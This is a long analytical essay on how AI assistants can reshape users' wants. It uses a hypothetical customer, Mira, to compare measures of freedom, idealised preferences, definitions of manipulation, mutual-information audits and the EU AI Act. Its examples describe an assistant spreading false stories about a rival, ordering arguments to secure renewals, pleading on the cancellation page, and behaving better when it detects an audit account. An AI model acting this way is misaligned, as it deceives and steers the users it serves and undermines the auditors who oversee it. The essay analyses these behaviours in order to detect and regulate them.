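- The person can compare it, all things considered, with their favourite. Bob can compare medicine with farming, but he can't sensibly compare farming with being the number nine.
- The person isn't indifferent between the two. Someone who would happily toss a coin between an espresso and an americano expresses nothing by picking one.
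- Their concerns do not all rank it below the favourite. Bob has no concern that favours being beaten to death over living a fulfilling life, so he expresses nothing extra by declining the beating.

An option now counts as essential if it is Bob's favourite or meets these conditions. After the ban he ranks medicine below farming, so he can compare the two and isn't indifferent. For the remaining condition, Costella examines five accounts of adaptive preferences and finds that, in all of them, the person's separate concerns still rank the options as they did before. Colburn and Welsch think people like Bob only change how much weight each concern gets, and Elster thinks Bob would return to medicine if he could. Some of Bob's concerns therefore still favour medicine. Both careers are essential by both his old and new preferences, so C₁ beats C₂ by 2 to 1 either way, and the ban counts as a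 loss in the ranking.

The hybrid that breaks ties by number gives the same result more simply. By Bob's new preferences the two sets tie on farming, and C₁ ranks higher because it is larger. But under the hybrid, banning a job that nobody could possibly want would also count as a loss, whereas Costella's condition about concerns would exclude that job.

Costella raises a difficult case for her own method. Chris orders noodles with tofu, and he ranks steak lower on all his relevant concerns (animals, sustainability and good food). Yet he still seems to express something by refusing the steak. She replies that his refusal expresses something only because other people like steak, and that it would mean little in a society without meat lovers. This is plausible, but it makes an option's value depend on what other people want, whereas her method was supposed to need little more than one person's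 preferences.

### When somebody else changes the want

Costella designed her answer for cases in which an option closes and the person's preferences change in response. Mira's preferences change without any of her options closing. Her option set is therefore the same before and after, so ranking the two by any single standard gives a tie, whether that standard is her old preferences, her new ones or a list of reasonable ones.

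The rules start to differ if the assistant makes her certain to want "keep" and her two other options then close, as in the earlier example.

| Rule | Effect of the influence | Effect of the later closures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | none | falls from 3 to 1 |
| Indirect utility, by her new preference | none | none |
| Kreps's sum or effective freedom, by her new preference alone | none | none |
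| Kreps's sum or effective freedom, by all three preferences she might have had | none | a loss |
| Puppe and Xu, if only the best option is essential | none | none |
| Reasonable preferences, if all three preferences are reasonable | none | falls from 3 to 1 |
| Costella's count, if some concern still favours each option | none | falls from 3 to 1 |
| Costella's count, if every concern now favours "keep" | falls from 3 to 1 | none |

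Costella's approach succeeds here if the assistant has only persuaded Mira to care more about convenience and less about fees. The rival's lower fees are still a reason to choose it, so her count reflects the loss when the rival closes. The expected value of her options, judged by her current wants, did not reflect that loss.

But Costella could assume that some of Bob's concerns still favoured medicine, because that follows from what philosophers mean by an adaptive preference. The assumption need not hold when somebody else has changed the preference. An assistant could convince Mira that the rival overcharges, loses its customers' money and sells their data, until none of her concerns favours it. An observer would have to ask about each of her concerns to know which row of the table applies.

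If the influence leads someone to rank the other options lower by every concern they have, Costella's count at least falls from 3 to 1 when that happens. It would fall by the same amount if the assistant's warnings were true. When the other options later close, the count doesn't fall any further. Costella accepts a limit of this kind. She imagines a woman in a conservative society who ranks a miniskirt below a long dress by every concern she has, because the society has shaped those concerns. Costella calls this higher-order adaptation, treats it as a separate problem, and says that her approach doesn't solve it. An assistant that advises someone every day for years might well have the same effect.

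The count can also change oddly while the assistant is shifting someone's preferences. Suppose Mira wants the rival and the assistant gradually persuades her to prefer the other option. At some point she will be indifferent between the two, and on a natural reading of Costella's conditions, one of them then stops counting. The score drops from 3 to 2, and a little more persuasion brings it back to 3.

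I think the more serious difficulty is about self-expression itself.

Costella says that a person who chooses a job under coercion doesn't express themselves by doing so. Similarly, if the assistant has reset the weights that Mira gives to her concerns, her choice of "keep" may express the assistant's influence more than her own character. Mira's score is still 3, because Costella counts the alternatives regardless of where the weights came from. Someone could therefore have a full score and express nothing of their own. This doesn't refute Costella, who claims only that alternatives are necessary for self-expression.

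### Counting what people choose

Some measures do react to influence, because they depend on what people choose as well as on what they could choose. Rommeswinkel describes one that Suppes proposed in 1996, which is the entropy of people's choices:

F = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that a person chooses option x. If customers like Mira choose with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, F is 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. If the assistant persuades all of them to keep it, F falls to 0.

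Rommeswinkel extends this measure to situations in which people affect one another's outcomes, such as the segregated buses of Montgomery, Alabama. When a driver told a black passenger to give up a seat, the passenger could refuse, so a simple count of options would include refusing. Only a handful of women refused, and they suffered for it. Rommeswinkel therefore measures freedom by the *mutual information* between people's strategies and their outcomes, which is roughly how much a person's strategy reveals about what will happen to them. When people have perfect control over their outcomes, this equals Suppes's entropy.

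Frequencies can mislead as well. Entropy also falls to 0 if every customer independently discovers that the assistant suits them. It rises to 1.10 if a persuader randomly splits the customers evenly among the three options, even though what they get has nothing to do with what they originally wanted.

Rommeswinkel's framework offers a way to handle the random persuader. It distinguishes choices attributed to people from choices attributed to nature, as when a policy maker learns that genes determine who dislikes bitter vegetables. An analyst could likewise attribute the customers' choices to the persuader, which would reduce the customers' measured control to 0. But the analyst would first have to decide that the new wants are not really the customers' own.

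### Which intuitions have to give way

Bob's case also yields a small proof that three attractive claims about freedom conflict:

- Closing the option that a person most wants makes them less free.
- Closing an option that they wouldn't choose anyway does not.
- A change in a person's wants cannot by itself alter which of two option sets offers more freedom.

While Bob wants to be a doctor, the claim about wanted options implies that C₁ ranks above C₂. Once he prefers farming, the claim about unchosen options implies that they tie. The ranking has changed although only his wants have, which the last claim rules out.

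Anyone who measures freedom therefore has to give up at least one of the three. Under indirect utility, the comparison can change when a person's wants change. Counting, reasonable preferences and Costella's approach all allow that a person can lose freedom when an option they wouldn't choose closes, but they disagree about which of these options matter.

Axioms cannot determine whose preferences, or which of a person's preferences, should decide that. Effective freedom satisfies the same axioms whether its list contains Mira's preferences from before the influence, her current ones, or all of them.

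Côté argues that options people don't currently want still matter because having options helps people learn about themselves and improve their preferences. If the assistant keeps Mira from ever trying the rival, she may lose that chance to learn even though the rival stays open. Côté also holds that the quality of people's options affects the value of their freedom, not how much of it they have. On that view, Mira is as free as she was before the influence, and her wants affect only the value of her freedom. Someone would still have to decide whether to judge that value by her current wants, her earlier ones, or, as in full-information theories, the wants she would have if she knew all the relevant facts.

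## Philosophical argument: current, earlier or idealised wants as the yardstick

Mira now wants to keep the assistant, but these *current wants* formed under its influence, and her *earlier wants* were still unsettled. Many philosophers would instead use her *idealised wants* as the yardstick, meaning the ones she would have under better conditions such as full information and careful reflection. Developers face a related choice of whether to train a system on what users wanted at the outset or on what they want at each moment.

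### Taking people as they are now

Theories that tie a good life to what people want rest on a modest intuition, which Noggle describes in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*: the goals we use to judge someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own. A person's current wants meet this condition automatically. If Mira insisted that she was content, a regulator who told her she was badly off would need a good reason to overrule her about her own money.

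But people do want things by mistake. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. A defender of current wants can handle this case by counting only what people want for its own sake, as the philosopher Donald Hubin does. The woman presumably wants a happy marriage and is wrong about which man would give her one. Likewise, if Mira wants low fees and wrongly believes that the rival overcharges, staying is bad for her even by her current wants.

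This doesn't help if the assistant has changed the things she wants for their own sake, say by teaching her to prize never having to think about money. Judged by her current wants, any such change counts as good once it has succeeded. Using current wants as the yardstick also gives the provider a bad incentive. A customer who prefers the rival gets 4 from staying, and the provider can raise this to 10 either by making the assistant as good for her as the rival is or by persuading her to like it as it stands. The provider will probably choose whichever is cheaper.

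### Holding people to what they wanted before

Measuring by earlier wants removes that incentive, because the assistant cannot now change what Mira wanted last year. By this yardstick, her certain choice of "keep" is worth 7, but that value depends on what she would have come to want if left alone, which is harder to establish than a recorded preference.

If people's earlier wants are the yardstick, learning counts as a loss. Suppose someone takes an evening class and comes to love opera. By the tastes she had when she enrolled, all her later nights at the opera are badly spent. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and supposes that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would recoil from the interracial marriages of 2000.

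One repair is to consult people's earlier wants about how their wants should change. The opera-goer enrolled because she hoped to acquire the taste, so the result is one she already wanted. Mira hired an assistant to look after her money and never asked it to change her preferences. This repair works for education that people choose, but much of the most valuable education happens to children who couldn't have asked for it and may have objected to it. It also fails for someone who has talked to an assistant since the age of six, because they have no wants about such change that predate the assistant's influence.

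### Counting several selves

If neither earlier nor current wants should be the only yardstick, perhaps both should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew develops this idea by treating a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group. He proposes that the person choose by a weighted average of what those selves value.

Take a version of Mira who clearly prefers the rival at first. If she moves to the rival and goes on preferring it, all her selves value that life at 10. If she stays and the assistant changes her wants after a year, her first-year self values the life at 4 and her later selves value it at 10. Over ten years with equal weights, the average is

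0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4

So the influence leaves her 0.6 worse off. If it had taken two years to work, she would have been 1.2 worse off, and if it had worked on the first day, the loss would have been almost nothing. With equal weights, then, faster persuasion counts as less harmful. Giving more weight to her present self would increase the loss, but someone has to choose the weights.

The wants used to judge a life can also depend on which life the person picks. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. Either way, they will prefer the option they didn't choose, so their preferences provide no stable standard. Bykvist also argues that we risk incoherence if we let preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us. AI assistants may produce the opposite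 pattern. If each assistant makes its users like it, Mira will approve of whichever one she picks, so her approval can't help her choose between them.

### What a fully informed person would want

Using idealised wants as the yardstick seems to avoid these difficulties, because Mira's current wants can be mistaken without her earlier wants being the standard. The best-known version is the *full-information account*, which holds that what is good for a person is what that person would want after fully grasping, in imagination as well as intellect, what each option would be like. Henry Sidgwick set out the basic idea in the nineteenth century, and Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed its modern forms. Brandt asked which wants would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Railton asked what a fully informed version of you would want *you* to want, given your actual situation.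 The difference matters because a fully informed Mira would have no use for financial advice, but she might well want the ordinary Mira to get some.

David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that wants make things good should idealise those wants at all. He compares them to a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, the reading would always be right and there would be nothing to repair. Enoch sees no reason to correct wants if they create value in the same way. Correcting them would make sense if they tracked a value that was already there, but then they wouldn't create that value.

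Sobel replies that the correction aims at ordinary facts about the options. To test which ice cream someone likes best, a tester cleans the person's palate between flavours and varies their order. These steps ensure that the person responds to the ice cream rather than to leftover toothpaste, without assuming that there is a right favourite. Similarly, a want formed under a false impression of an option is, in a sense, not a want for the option as it really is. Enoch was not persuaded and published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

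Sobel's answer seems good, but it only justifies giving people an accurate picture of their options. Suppose the assistant has convinced Mira that the rival loses customers' money, which is false, and has also made her care much more about convenience than she used to. Full information would remove the false belief but not the new concern for convenience, because that concern isn't a mistake about anything. So an informed version of today's Mira might stay while an informed version of last year's Mira would leave, and "keep" would score 10 by the first version's wants and 4 by the second's. Choosing which Mira to inform therefore still means choosing between current and earlier wants. Brandt's test has the same gap, because a want that the assistant had instilled deeply enough would survive exposure to the facts.

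There is also some doubt about whether anyone could be fully informed. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. He gave the example of a first kiss, which he recalls in the later article. To compare all your possible first kisses you would have to experience them, but after a few you could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone. Mira has a similar problem. After ten years with an assistant, she can't find out what it would have been like to spend those years becoming good with money. In 2009 Sobel still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available, despite these unanswered objections.

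Connie Rosati raised two further difficulties, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. First, the informed adviser may no longer care about what the person cares about. To grasp how much a tactless woman hurts her friends, her adviser must feel for those friends. If the woman herself lacks empathy, she may see no reason to listen, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. Second, Rosati doubts that one adviser could fully appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Appreciating each life takes a certain kind of person, and an adviser who could be both kinds might have no character left on which to base a preference.

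Norlin answers that Rosati doesn't show such an adviser to be impossible, and that her arguments apply only when "full information" means everything there is to know, not when it means as much as the person is capable of knowing. Rosati also objects that the account ties people to their present motivations, which may conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting those ideals among the motivations. For Mira, both replies point towards an adviser who is only modestly better informed than she is and who shares her hopes for herself. The remaining question is whether the assistant has influenced those hopes.

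### Extrapolating wants by machine

Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed idealised wants as the goal for a superintelligent machine. In his starting example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but his *volition*, as Yudkowsky uses the term, is for box B. *Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this idea to humanity as a whole. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, and it would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article, presents it as a goal to attempt only if one is extremely confident of being able to align an advanced AI with complicated goals.

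Yudkowsky names three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable:

- *Spread* means that the result is unpredictable. Perhaps there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can narrow it down further.
- *Muddle* means that the wants conflict. You would complain if you got the banana and also if you didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

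He wants the machine to be slow to act on distant or widely spread wishes and quicker to heed them as warnings. If unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a decent reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes there are. Where humanity's wishes depend on decisions it hasn't yet made, the machine should leave the options open. (Later in the same essay he demotes some of his rules about agreement and influence from the core of the design to something people might adopt once it was running.)

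The rule about spread gives unused options a value they lack when current wants are the yardstick. If careful extrapolation doesn't settle whether Mira would want the rival, the rival is worth preserving even though she has no interest in it today.

Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers must choose a starting procedure and that different starting procedures might settle on different final ones, each best by its own standard. This doesn't trouble him much, as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, thinks the problem is serious for anyone who hopes idealised wants will settle what is valuable. He imagines learning that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, regularly turns its readers into egoists, and that it would do the same to him. His idealised self would be an egoist, and glad of it, if it had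 read the novel, but would otherwise remain an altruist. Full information seems to require reading the novel, but to his present self that looks like brainwashing.

An idealiser might look for a procedure that is right whatever the person thinks of it. Carlsmith considers full information the best candidate, but knowing all the facts doesn't settle a conflict between two things a person values for their own sake. The idealiser might instead use the procedure the person now favours. But people are often torn about procedures too, and this option treats their views on procedure as the only ones that can't be mistaken. Or the idealiser might use the procedure the person would favour after idealisation, but this is circular, and a brainwashed person can sincerely endorse the brainwashing, believing it showed them the truth.

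### The order of the arguments

In a small invented model, one person can reach two different endpoints from the same arguments. Mira is undecided between the assistant and the rival. There is one good argument for the assistant, with a force of 3, and two for the rival, with a force of 2 each. An argument counts in full if she is undecided or already leans its way, and counts half if she leans against it. Positive numbers mean she leans towards the assistant.

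| Order in which she hears them | Her lean after each argument | Endpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| assistant, rival, rival | 3, then 2, then 1 | keep |
| rival, assistant, rival | −2, then −0.5, then −2.5 | switch |
| rival, rival, assistant | −2, then −4, then −2.5 | switch |

She hears all three arguments in every row, so she is equally well informed in each. If all three counted in full, the total would be −1 and she would switch. An assistant that puts its own argument first still gets her to stay, without lying or hiding anything.

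The halving may be a bias that a proper idealisation would remove. However, people who have taken a principle to heart normally judge later arguments by it, and doing so is part of holding a principle. Carlsmith asks what would count as a bias about values if there is no independent truth for the judgement to miss, and any answer adds a value judgement to the procedure.

An assistant that computes the result needs even less cooperation from Mira. It could simulate her hearing the arguments, pick the first row, and report that a fully informed Mira would stay, and she could hardly check. Yudkowsky warns that a helpful human shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. (He thinks different precautions apply to machines.) Berlin had much the same fear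 about rulers who speak for people's true selves. Mira isn't protesting, so the warning gives her little protection.

A more honest computation would try all the orders and publish the spread. If Mira had stayed in every row, the order would not have mattered. As it is, she stays in one row out of three, so if the rows count equally, "keep" is worth

⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 4 = 6

and a reader who sees the range knows not to lean on the 6. Carlsmith allows that idealisation can still rule things out when the endpoints differ, since hardly any plausible version of him would devote his life to eating bricks. Idealised wants may therefore be reliable about disasters and unreliable about which financial service to use.

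### Are adapted wants a special problem?

Philosophers have argued for decades about people who are content with very little because they have never had a chance of more. Bob, who came to prefer farming after a ban on medical training, is a mild case. Jon Elster, drawing on the fable of the fox and the sour grapes, thinks the problem is how the want changes. The fox's taste shifts without his noticing, to spare him frustration, whereas a Stoic who deliberately learns to want less is not being irrational. Martha Nussbaum is concerned instead with what people go without. Her examples include Indian women who put up with violence or lower pay because they had never thought they had a right to anything better. She argues that everyone should have certain central capabilities, such as bodily health and some control over their surroundings, whether or not they ask for them.

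Serene Khader also starts from flourishing but is warier of outsiders' judgement. On her account, a preference is suspect if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change under better conditions. She denies that people with such preferences generally lack autonomy, since many are making the best trade-off available to them, and she wants development workers to deliberate with them instead of overriding them.

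Dale Dorsey has called adaptive preferences a red herring. He argues that when such a preference deserves less weight, the reason is something else about it, not the fact that it adapted. On this view, the objection in Bob's case would be to the ban. If Mira's assistant scared her with false stories about the rival, the objection would be to those stories.

Dorsey seems right that "adaptive" is a poor name for what went wrong with Mira, since none of her options had closed and forced her to adapt. Elster's idea of a change behind someone's back fits her case better. Nussbaum's and Khader's standards would identify the harm done by an assistant that isolated its users or ruined their health, but a woman who overpays slightly for a pleasant financial service is still flourishing. Even if adaptation is never itself the wrong, it is a useful warning to whoever is measuring, because it makes contentment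 weak evidence that all is well.

### Judging how the want came about

All three yardsticks depend on choosing the right set of wants. Ruan instead asks whether the person was in a position to form wants well, and contrasts induced wants with commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. The tests are whether people have meaningful options, understand the relevant consequences, can refuse or leave, can still revise their goals, and have a say in governing the systems that shape their choices. John Christman's account of freedom also depends on how a desire arose, but Ruan's tests apply to the system as much as to the person.

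This fits Carlsmith's conclusion. He treats his possible idealised selves as advisers he may consult and overrule, because working out who he would become cannot replace deciding who to be. A person can make that decision only while they can still revise their ends.

Here is how the yardsticks judge Mira's certain choice of "keep" in three versions of her story. In one, the assistant showed her a real saving on her insurance, and an informed Mira would stay. In the other two, it frightened her with false stories about the rival. Her informed wants are what Mira, as she was before the influence, would come to want if she were informed. For simplicity, we assume this process has only one endpoint.

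| Yardstick | Real saving | Frightened, and informed Mira would switch | Frightened, but informed Mira would stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current wants | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Earlier wants | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Idealised wants | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| How the want formed | passes | fails | fails |

Neither Mira's current wants nor her earlier ones distinguish between the three stories. Under the idealised-wants standard, the fear counts as a problem only when it leads her to the wrong provider. The last column, where the assistant lied to her and happened to do her a favour, counts as a problem only under the process standard.

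"Endorsed on reflection" is the weakest of Ruan's conditions, for the reason Carlsmith gives about brainwashing. An assistant that can make Mira want to stay can probably also make her approve of how she came to want it.

Process standards don't measure how well a person's life is going, because someone can understand everything, be free to refuse and still choose badly. Most ordinary attachments would also fail these standards. A child who grows up loving a home town never had the consequences explained or was offered a right to refuse, and would probably have loved a different town just as much, but it would be absurd to call that love defective. Process standards work better as duties for those who build AI systems than as a test of which wants are really a person's own.

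### What each yardstick needs

Current wants are the cheapest to measure. A survey will do, or a forced choice with no default.

To use earlier wants as the yardstick, someone has to record people's preferences before they first use the system, and keep the record where the provider can't edit it. Because wants also change without the system, a comparison group of similar people who have never used it is needed too. This group would supply figures like the 50%, 30% and 20% in Mira's example. Such a group will be hard to find once nearly everybody has an assistant.

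Nobody can observe idealised wants directly. Yudkowsky imagines a machine working them out from a complete readout of a person's brain, or at least a model of their mind. A rougher method is to give people accurate information from a source with no stake in the answer, vary its order at random, give them time to reflect and measure how much they agree at the end. The result still depends on the wants they started with, so researchers would have to compare people the system already influences with people it does not.

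An auditor can test the process standard by checking whether users know what the provider earns when they renew, and how long it takes to leave. The ability to revise one's ends is harder to test, but an auditor could give users a good reason to change and see how they respond. If the rival halved its fees and Mira wouldn't even look at the offer, that would be worrying, though she might just be busy. If thousands of customers ignored the offer while similar people without the assistant took it up, busyness would be unlikely to explain the difference.

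## Conceptual and legal analysis: telling persuasion from manipulation

A measure of how an assistant changes people's wants should not count teaching or honest argument as a loss, so it needs some account of what manipulation is. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss proposals for recommender systems that don't make this distinction, including one that equates manipulation with any significant change in preference. They object that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that some exist to do so. A program that puts maths exercises in the best order for a pupil is useless unless it changes what the pupil believes. Someone might even ask a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics.

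### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The philosopher Joseph Raz held that coercion interferes with people's options, while manipulation leaves their options unchanged and corrupts how they decide and what they come to prefer. If he is right, manipulation cannot be detected by counting options. Philosophers disagree about what this corruption consists of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most of their answers into three groups.

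Some hold that a manipulator bypasses the target's reasoning. If subliminal advertising worked as well as people imagine, a message flashed too fast to notice would sell drinks without the buyer thinking at all, which would clearly be manipulation. Everyday influence rarely bypasses reasoning so completely, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly, as hidden influence. Their definition covers an assistant that gets Mira to stay by putting its own best argument first, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parent can see both the nagging and its purpose. A still broader definition, covering any influence that isn't rational, would count graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview as manipulation.

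Others think manipulation is a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state such as a false belief, a misplaced fear or undue guilt. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello, and so does an assistant that frightens Mira with false stories about the rival. But suppose a man tells a friend, truthfully, that he will drop her if she goes on a trip without him. She believes nothing false, and her fear of losing him is reasonable, yet this is emotional blackmail. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk calls trickery the most influential account and grants that it avoids the counterexamples that undermined its competitors, but he argues that it fails too. It is also hard to apply to software, because Robert Noggle's original version requires the mental state to be faulty by the manipulator's own standards, and an AI system may not have any.

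On the remaining account, manipulators apply pressure that falls short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with him. Emotional blackmail and nagging fit this account easily. It doesn't cover Iago, who deceives Othello and has no need to threaten him. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

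In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that trickery and pressure both manipulate people by inducing a mistake. Under pressure, the mistake is to act against one's better judgement. Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, thinks no definition of manipulation will succeed. He describes it as a cluster of features that an influence can have to a greater or lesser degree, with no sharp boundary. He also denies that manipulation is typically bad, since small manipulations help people get along. If Cohen is right, a measure can only show how manipulative an influence is, and somebody has to choose the point at which to act.

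An assistant has to present options in some order, but that doesn't make every deliberate choice of order acceptable, though providers might argue that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good counterexample. Passengers on a packed underground train can't avoid bumping into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

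### Four criteria for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues adapted this literature to systems that manipulate people although their designers never meant them to. They proposed four criteria:

- *Incentive*: influencing people raises the reward that the system receives in training. Researchers can look for this by drawing a diagram of causes and checking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the person's state of mind.
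- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness. It separates a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a random trial during training.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: the person ends up worse off than if the system had not acted.

If Mira's provider trains its assistant by rewarding it for renewals, the assistant has an incentive to affect what she wants if it can. A researcher could test for intent by making scare stories ineffective and checking whether the assistant switches to another tactic that works.

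Judging whether an AI system harmed a user by changing what she wants requires a baseline for comparison. What she wanted at the start is a poor baseline, because changes that came from learning would then count as harm. If the baseline is instead what she would have come to want without the system, someone must decide whether "without" means having no assistant, a competitor's assistant, or one that gives random advice.

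Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. On their view, a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This seems wrong for cases of open pressure. Suppose the assistant pleads with Mira whenever she opens the cancellation page, and she eventually gives in, annoyed. They would have to call that coercion, although all three of her options are still open.

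Later work has made the criteria more precise without settling them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies them to European law and keeps covertness only as a proxy for manipulation. More covertness will on average mean more manipulation, but relying on it backfires in some cases. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them. This definition puts more weight on the aim than Carroll and colleagues did. For example, Mira may see that the assistant is arguing for itself and still not know that its maker has trained it to win renewals.

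The same paper uses shifts in users' beliefs as a sign of manipulation. This is reasonable in an experiment, where the researchers have given the model its hidden objective and can check whether beliefs move towards it. Outside the laboratory, a shift in belief might just as well result from good teaching.

Klenk's own account replaces intent with negligence. He thinks manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reason to do what the manipulator wants. A program might try out thousands of screen designs and keep whichever sells most. It is hard to say that such a program intends anything, but on Klenk's view it can still manipulate customers, because nothing in the procedure checks whether the winning design gives them a reason to buy. An auditor could look for such a check without settling what the program intends.

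### The same choice whatever the person wanted

The AI researcher Alex Turner suggested a test that needs no information about incentives, intentions or awareness. He regards a system's policy, meaning its way of acting in each situation, as manipulative if it robustly steers people to a particular choice regardless of what they wanted beforehand. His example is a person who asks an AI system for help in choosing shoes. If he would have ended up with blue shoes whatever his taste had been, the system has probably manipulated him. (Turner was arguing for *non-obstruction*, the requirement that switching on an AI system should not make people less able to achieve any of a range of goals.)

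Suppose the shopper was equally likely to start out wanting blue, black or red. With a helpful system he buys the colour he wanted, so his original taste predicts the purchase. The manipulative system gets him to buy blue whatever he originally wanted.

Mutual information turns this into a number. Let W be what a person wanted before the influence and C what they finally choose. The *responsiveness* of the choice to the earlier want is

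I(W; C) = Σ p(w, c) · log₂ [p(c | w) / p(c)]

where the sum runs over all pairs of wants and choices, p(c | w) is the probability of choosing c for someone who wanted w, and p(c) is the probability of choosing c overall. The result is in bits. For the shopper it is 1.58 with the helpful system, the most that three options allow, and 0 with the manipulative one.

For Mira, imagine a large number of customers like her, of whom 50% want to keep the assistant, 30% want the rival and 20% want to manage alone. If nobody influences them, they all choose what they wanted, so p(c | w) is 1 for every pair that occurs:

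0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 1.49

After the influence everyone chooses "keep". Both p(c | w) and p(c) are then 1, the logarithm is 0, and so is the responsiveness.

The 1.49 is Suppes's entropy for the same customers, calculated with base-2 logarithms (bits) instead of natural logarithms. Unlike entropy, responsiveness correctly falls to 0 if a persuader splits the customers at random, because their choices no longer depend on what they wanted.

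### True warnings and partial manipulation

The test does worse in other cases. Here are five versions of what might happen to Mira's fellow customers:

| What happens | Responsiveness | Customers who get what they first wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody influences them | 1.49 bits | 100% |
| False stories persuade everyone to stay | 0 bits | 50% |
| A true report persuades everyone to stay | 0 bits | 50% |
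| False stories work only on an anxious tenth | 1.20 bits | 95% |
| A persuader swaps the wants of those who meant to leave | 1.49 bits | 50% |

Suppose the rival really has been losing its customers' money, and the assistant shows everyone the auditors' report. They all stay, and they are right to. The score is 0, the same as when the assistant makes the story up. A low score shows that people's earlier wants have stopped mattering, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that anyone has wronged them.

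A high score doesn't rule out manipulation either. In the fourth row, one customer in ten is anxious enough to believe anything frightening, and anxious customers start out with the same mix of wants as the rest. By Turner's test the assistant has manipulated them, since they all stay regardless of what they wanted. But the score for the whole population is still 1.20, because the other 90% choose according to what they want. Separate scores would be 0 for the anxious customers and 1.49 for everyone else. An auditor can only calculate these after identifying the susceptible customers, and the assistant may have better information about who they are than the auditor does.

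In the last row, a persuader makes everyone who wanted the rival want to manage alone, and vice versa. Half the customers end up with something they didn't originally want. Responsiveness doesn't change, because customers' earlier wants still predict their choices perfectly, with the two options swapped. So responsiveness should be read alongside the value of people's choices judged by their earlier wants, which falls from 10 to 7 here.

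Telling the true report from the false stories requires a test that varies the facts instead of the wants. An auditor could set up trial accounts in which the rival is sometimes sound and sometimes failing. An honest assistant would warn customers when the rival was failing and otherwise let them go, while a manipulative one would talk them into staying either way. This distinction is close to the philosopher Moti Gorin's suggestion that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The test also deals with misleading truths. Carroll and colleagues mention someone who keeps a friend off a plane by talking about recent crashes, all of them real. That person would presumably bring up the crashes however safe the flight was.

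The method has limits. An assistant might recognise a trial account and behave better than usual. And if it persuades Mira that she should care less about fees and more about her free time, the auditor may have no fact to vary.

### What the EU prohibits

European lawmakers had to write a rule that courts could apply even though philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Lawmakers amended the article in July 2026 to add bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, for reasons given in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The clause on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), is unchanged in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

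The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* split the clause into four conditions. One is simply that somebody markets, supplies or uses the AI system. The others are harder to prove:

- *Technique*: the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- *Distorted behaviour*: the techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
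- *Harm*: the distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

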